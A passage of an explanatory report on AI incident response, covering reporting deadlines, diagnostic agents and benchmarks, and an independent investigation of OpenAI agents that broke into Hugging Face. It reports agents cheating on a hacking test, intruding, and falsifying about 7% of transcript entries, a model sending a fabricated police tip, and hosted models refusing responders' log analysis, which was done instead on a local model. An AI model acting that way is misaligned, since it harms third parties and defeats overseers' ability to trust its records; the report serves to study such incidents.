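| RAISE Act | 72 hours | Determining that an incident occurred, as the governor's office described it at signing | 1 January 2027 |

The AI Act's dates for high-risk systems reflect a postponement that took effect in July 2026. Providers of these systems must report an incident as soon as they establish a causal link between it and the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, with 15 days as the outer limit.

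All of these deadlines depend on what the company knows, so a slow diagnosis can delay a report without breaking any of them. In the Hugging Face break-in, a deadline that runs from awareness of the event would have started by 17 July, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about it. One that runs from awareness of the model's involvement would have started on 20 July, when OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents. Counting from 20 July, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 23 July and a 15-day limit on 4 August. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, so neither limit would have made it act sooner. These dates assume that the attack met each law's definition of a reportable incident. SB 53, for example, mainly covers events that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk.

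Other delays have been much longer. TechRadar reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July and that this went undetected for 72 days. A reporting period that begins when someone becomes aware of an incident could not have started in that time. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. Under such a policy, the Australian authorities would have had six days left to save their logs, and the three companies' logs would probably have been deleted already.

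A company that has to report within 72 hours of "determining" that an incident occurred has some reason to delay the determination. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also started the reporting period when a developer learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred, which is harder to postpone.

Starting the clock at the first suspicion would instead produce too many reports. If companies reported every alert from the hypothetical monitor, the authority would receive about 57 reports for each real incident, and its staff might come to ignore reports as engineers come to ignore alerts. But a report usually costs a company much less than a pause, so reporting should require a lower probability of a real incident than stopping the system does. For high-risk systems, the AI Act limits the cost of reporting by letting a provider file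 an incomplete first report and finish it as the diagnosis progresses.

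## Using AI to diagnose incidents, 2023 to 2026

A responder who has 30 minutes to show that an alert is false needs a fast diagnosis, and since 2023 engineers have tried to get one from language models. The first systems made a single guess from an incident's description. *TriCalRAG* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026) reports that in 2023 Ahmed and colleagues studied a model's suggested causes and remedies for more than 40,000 real incidents.

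A model's single guess at a diagnosis can read well and still be wrong. In *TrioXpert*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave one model the measurements, logs and request records from 20 incidents. Two experienced on-call engineers reviewed its reports and found that half of the conclusions were factually wrong. Even the plausible ones often depended on intermediate steps the model had invented. Useful evidence was also sparse. During one database timeout, only 12 of more than 8,000 recorded steps were abnormal.

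### How a diagnostic agent works

A diagnostic agent works in a loop instead of making a single guess. When it receives an alert, it queries the system's telemetry (the measurements, logs and traces the system records about itself), proposes causes, tests them and reports the one the evidence supports. If no cause passes the tests, it hands the case to a person with a record of what it tried.

Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that responds first when the company's system for building and testing code fails. A coordinating agent sends other agents to search the measurements, logs, recent code changes and past incidents, and combines their findings into a report. It also updates a file of lessons from earlier incidents and reads it before each investigation.

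One evening an engineer learned that about 44 tests on a new service were not running. Claude found that they had stopped running that morning, when somebody turned on a feature flag, a switch that activates new code. A colleague turned the flag off. Three minutes later Claude confirmed that the rules for skipping the tests were gone and the error rate was normal.

The timing showed only a correlation, because other things had probably changed that morning too. Turning off the flag tested whether it was the cause. Checking the skip rules made the test stronger, since an error rate can return to normal for unrelated reasons.

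Anthropic reports that half of Claude's first analyses arrive within 14 minutes of an incident being opened, and that the fastest identify the cause in four minutes or less. It acknowledges that Claude's first analysis is not always right but does not say how often it is wrong. Anthropic's article also promotes a product that the company sells.

### TSGuard

In *TSGuard*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) built a diagnostic agent for people who run AI workloads on Microsoft's Azure cloud. They analysed about 1,300 incidents from April 2023 to March 2024. The median time to mitigate an incident was 52.5 hours, and problems with graphics processors (GPUs) accounted for 52% of the incidents.

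The symptoms were weak evidence of the cause. One user saw an error about an invalid GPU number, while processor use and network traffic fell. Rebooting cleared the error, but it returned when training resumed. The cause was incompatible GPU driver versions in the user's packaged software and the virtual machine, not a faulty GPU.

A general-purpose model may also lack the information about a particular system that it needs to choose a useful test. In another case, the software could not open a network device because the user had configured it to use one reserved for control traffic. GPT-4o diagnosed faulty hardware and suggested checking with a standard tool. That tool is unavailable inside containers on those machines even when the hardware works, so a failed check would have seemed to confirm the wrong diagnosis.

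TSGuard first retrieves the five past incidents most similar to the user's description, keeps at most two, and runs test scripts for their causes. This resembles the search by symptom in Rasmussen's research and has the same weakness, because two incidents can have similar descriptions but different causes.

If the tests confirm nothing, TSGuard searches a tree of known causes, with six broad categories, 28 subcategories and 97 specific faults. At each branch, the model picks up to three likely options and explores the most likely first. Engineers have assigned tests to the faults beforehand. When the results do not support a fault, the agent goes back and tries another branch. If no branch leads to a supported fault, it uses the results it already has to propose causes outside the tree. If that fails too, it sends the support team a report.

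Yang and colleagues built the system using 570 incidents and tested it on the next 208 by date. The counts below are averages over several runs.

| Stages in use | Incidents resolved, out of 208 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Past incidents only | 107.0 | 51.4% |
| Past incidents and the tree | 174.9 | 84.0% |
| All three stages | 179.6 | 86.3% |

They also report F1 scores, which combine the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of real cases it finds. Micro F1 weights every incident equally, while macro F1 weights every category equally. The two scores can differ widely here because 115 of the 208 incidents involved GPUs. If graders looked only at the five broad categories in the test set, a program that always answered "GPU" would have a micro F1 of about 0.55 but a macro F1 of about 0.14.

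TSGuard's macro F1 was 0.816. RCACopilot, an earlier system that matches an incident to past ones and guesses once, scored 0.380, though Yang and colleagues tested it without the stage that collects extra information. A version of TSGuard that ran every available test and gave the model all the results, with no method for weighing them, scored only 0.427, because small random variations in some tests distracted the model from the important ones. It also took 830 seconds on average, compared with 304 for TSGuard itself.

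TSGuard depends heavily on its list of causes. When Yang and colleagues removed a simple fault from the tree, accuracy on that fault fell from 100% to 75%, and for another it fell to about 94%. For a complex mismatch between software versions, it fell from 42.5% to zero. They saw few new kinds of incident during the year, so this weakness may rarely matter on Azure. But they had excluded incidents with no clear cause, which are the most likely to be missing from any list.

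### Finding the cause in recorded failures

Researchers compare diagnostic agents on shared collections of recorded failures. OpenRCA has 335 cases from a banking system, a telecoms system and an online market, with 68 gigabytes of telemetry. For each case, the model has to find one or two causes within a 30-minute period and name the failed component, reason and starting time for each. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) reports that the best early result, with a specialised agent, was about 11%.

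In November 2026, *DataTrace* (2026) still described strong models as solving well under half of the cases. This upper limit indicates that the test remains hard, but measuring how much models have improved would require exact scores.

*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) examined how OpenRCA's own agent fails. The agent often left some of the available files unread and tended to choose the first anomaly it detected, which in a cascade may be a peripheral symptom rather than the root cause. Its estimates of when a fault began also tended to fall on the boundaries of the 30-minute period in the question, which suggests that it was sometimes guessing from the question instead of using the data.

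In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tried to separate failures caused by poor reasoning from those caused by poor tools. They tested six models on OpenRCA and a second dataset, with and without an agent loop, and sorted the errors into 16 common types of reasoning failure. They used another language model to label the errors, so some labels may be wrong.

A model can guess the right answer without diagnosing the fault. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) checks whether an agent also collected the evidence that its answer requires. On one simulated online shop, GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis with incomplete evidence in 33.1% of all cases. In these cases, an agent typically read an error in a log, guessed the associated fault correctly and never checked the faulty part. Qwen3-14B, a smaller model, collected all the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion in 21.7% of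 cases.

Those guesses are the clearest evidence in the research that models can mistake correlation for cause. If a log message usually accompanies a certain fault, a model that has learned the association will do well on typical test cases but badly when a different fault produces the same message. A responder may then repair the suspected part and find that nothing improves. OpenRCA 2.0 grades the chain of causes as well as the answer, and *DataTrace* reports that a large share of correct answers on it lacked support.

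Anthropic's article does not report how often Claude makes this mistake. In its clearest warning about untested explanations, an engineer rather than Claude had inferred a cause from a configuration file before checking the measurements. Claude added a lesson to its file: "Config tells you what could go wrong; metrics tell you what did."

### Which agent made the mistake

When several agents share a task, an operator may need to know which one caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, a 2025 paper, introduced the Who&When benchmark to test whether a model can work this out. The benchmark contains failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents, some designed by people and some generated automatically. People annotated each failure in detail, and a model has to identify the agent responsible and the step where things went wrong.

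Finding the right step is harder than finding the right agent. If five agents take ten steps each, a random guess has a 20% chance of being right about the agent and a 2% chance of being right about the step. Knowing the agent may be enough to decide which one to pause, but an engineer needs to know the step to correct the agent's instructions.

The question may not have a single answer. Suppose one agent misreads a price, a second copies it without checking, and a third places the order. Correcting any of these steps would have prevented the bad order, just as removing any of three conditions would have prevented Cloudflare's outage. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, a benchmark from 2026, therefore examines a failure from several perspectives. Research on the problem has grown quickly, and the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) cites at least ten later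 works on it.

### What the benchmarks leave out

OpenRCA has agents identify at most two causes, but Anthropic had three overlapping faults in its servers in 2025, and engineers had several failures to fix in the AWS outage. An agent that stopped after reporting the first real fault would have diagnosed only part of the problem, and many users would still have received bad answers.

Some benchmarks also use faults that researchers created. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) uses RCAEval alongside OpenRCA. RCAEval's 270 cases come from three open-source demonstration systems in which researchers deliberately caused problems with processors, memory, disks, networks or code. Every case therefore has a known answer, but every fault also belongs to a category somebody had already thought of. The same is true of OpenRCA, which has 28 categories of cause. Most lists of categories would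 not have included what Hugging Face's responders faced in July 2026, an intruder from another company's test.

Another gap is incidents with missing data, since a benchmark has to supply enough telemetry for graders to defend the answer. At FirstEnergy in 2003, the alarms had stopped, and at Anthropic in 2025, privacy rules kept engineers from reading many of the bad conversations. In such cases the best answer may be that the evidence is insufficient, but that answer earns no credit if the score counts only correct causes.

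The mix of cases can also make a useless system look competent. Patel and colleagues tested models on 600 short log extracts, half normal and half abnormal. A program that called every extract abnormal would be right half the time and find every abnormal one, giving it an F1 score of 0.67. The two models in the main experiment averaged lower, at 0.644 and 0.560. Patel and colleagues therefore also report how often each model predicts an anomaly. They asked the models to explain the causes but did not score the explanations.

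### Who should take the first call

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that agents should respond to alerts first and page a person only when they get stuck. He thinks companies set alert thresholds high because human attention is scarce. If an agent can investigate cheaply, a company could monitor much weaker signals, such as a 3% slowdown, before they lead to outages. The agent would close false alarms with a written explanation. For real faults, it would propose code changes for an engineer to accept or reject. Tane is building a company on this idea.

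The invented monitor described earlier illustrates the possible gain. It sent 5,085 alerts, of which 90 were real. Suppose an agent correctly closes 95% of the false alerts but also wrongly closes 10% of the real ones. People would then get about 331 pages, almost a quarter of them real, compared with 1.8% before, but they would never hear about nine real incidents. If people would have caught all 90 themselves, using the agent is worthwhile only when a missed incident does less harm than about 530 needless pages. In practice, people who get 5,085 pages also miss some real incidents, so the agent compares better than this calculation suggests.

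Tane suggests a trial in which an agent with read-only access investigates a team's noisiest alert for two weeks, while the team counts how often an engineer reached a conclusion that the agent did not. This would be a weak test, because if 98 of 100 alerts are false, an agent that closed every one would agree with the engineers 98 times. Replaying past alerts that turned out to be real would be a stronger test.

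Hochstein (2026) replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He expects that some teams will adopt Tane's proposal and that the agents will fix many incidents. He worries about incidents that an agent cannot handle but tries to fix anyway. Each attempt changes the system, so the engineers who join later have to understand the original fault, the agent's changes and the agent itself. They may even have to fight an agent that keeps intervening.

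He supports this by arguing that a controller has to be complex enough to match the situations it handles, which is why a language model might be able to do the job. But that complexity also makes the controller's behaviour harder to predict. He points to OpenAI's agents, which in July pursued their goals in ways no reasonable colleague would.

The comparison with OpenAI is imperfect because those agents were taking a hacking test and had a reason to cheat. The AWS outage in October 2025 is closer to what he describes because simple automation kept removing healthy machines until engineers turned part of it off. The outage supports his concern about automation in general, but nobody has yet shown that language models would make such failures more common.

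Much of the dispute depends on what the agent may change. TSGuard only diagnoses, because Yang and colleagues consider unsupervised repairs too risky. Anthropic's starter kit for other companies also gives Claude read-only access. An agent that can't change the system can still mislead people or overload a struggling server with queries, but it can't make a series of bad repairs. Tane would let an engineer judge proposed code changes, but his plan also allows some automatic fixes, which Hochstein fears most.

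### Less practice and harder cases

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge made the related argument that automation takes over routine work and leaves people responsible for abnormal situations. They get less practice and harder problems, so they need more skill and training than before. Kalache (2026) applies this to on-call engineers in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*. He predicts that the average incident will become shorter but that complex ones will take much longer, because the engineers will no longer know their systems well.

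TSGuard's results support the first half of Bainbridge's argument. In one run, the system failed on 28 of the 208 incidents. Engineers had originally taken a median of 122.6 hours to mitigate those 28, more than twice the median for all incidents. If a company used TSGuard, its support engineers would mainly see cases like these.

The loss of skill is harder to establish. Kalache predicts it but offers no measurements, and he works for Rootly, which sells incident-response software and has helped build a simulator for training responders. His main example is TransAsia Airways Flight 235, whose crew misidentified an engine problem and crashed 117 seconds after the first warning. One accident can show how quickly a wrong diagnosis becomes fatal, but it can't establish whether automation had weakened the crew's skills.

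Even a rise in repair times would not prove Kalache right. In the TSGuard study, the mean time to mitigate was 83.0 hours for all incidents and 164.4 hours for those the agent could not resolve. If the agent handled the rest, the average for human responders would nearly double even if no one lost skill. A fair test would compare how a team handles the same kinds of hard incident before and after it adopts agents, or give teams with and without agents the same simulated fault.

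People can practice without real outages. Airline captains have training or a proficiency check every six months, and Bainbridge recommended simulation and regular hands-on control. A team could also let people take some routine calls, though repairs would be slower. Asking an agent to explain its diagnosis is easier, but Kalache doubts that explanations can replace practice.

### When the model refuses the evidence

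After the July break-in, Hugging Face's responders first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events using commercial language models hosted by other companies. The records contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a responder from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

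The responders switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on their own computers. It helped them reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days but does not report how many errors the model made.

Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the records from reaching another company. Hugging Face concludes that responders should choose and test such a model before an incident, but says the case is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. A provider could exempt verified responders from those safeguards, but SANS, a security-training organisation, says in *SEC536* that a process for granting exceptions is not an adequate substitute for a model that responders have already tested. Its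 advice makes sense for the first hours of an incident, when waiting for approval could be harmful.

### The investigation by METR and Redwood

In August 2026, two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved. They published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) the same month. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could remove non-public information from their account. They say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions.

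In July, METR had described the access that a thorough independent investigation needs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The table compares that access with what the investigators had.

| Access METR called for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
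| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, since the origin of the behaviour in training was outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days at OpenAI's offices |

They could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request data. The first set contained about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection could have made the agents look more uniformly involved than they were. OpenAI later provided 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from a broader search for agents that had used the message board.

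To check how complete the records were, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their sample had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. This was a good check because it tested one set of records against another, but both sets came from OpenAI, and agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsified entries the researchers found were small and obvious, but subtler ones would have been harder to detect.

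Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. Wijk and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, often through layers of sub-agents, using about $400,000 in computing credits provided by OpenAI. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers checked what they could but had to accept much of it unverified.

Wijk and colleagues found errors that they had missed for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, which may have made the agents' reasoning seem more sensible or their cooperation more impressive. Wijk and colleagues believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but nobody could have done a comparable investigation by hand in the time available.

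An AI model used to diagnose an incident may deceive its users as well as make mistakes. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the evidence, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have detected one.

Spot checks work better for careless errors than for deliberate ones. Suppose a report contains 1,000 statements, and investigators check 100 at random. If 10% are wrong, the investigators will almost certainly find some errors and can estimate the error rate. If only five are false, but those five hide the most important events, the investigators will miss all five 59% of the time. They would do better to check the statements that the main conclusions depend on, though a misleading summary can also leave out the statements that matter.

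A model from a different family could have cross-checked the analysis, as the federal practices of October 2026 recommend. Hugging Face had used such a model by accident, because it switched to GLM-5.2 before it knew whose agents had attacked it. A model from a second family would be less biased toward protecting the first, but agreement between them would not prove the analysis correct, because both could miss the same falsified entry. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, independently written programs failed on the same inputs.
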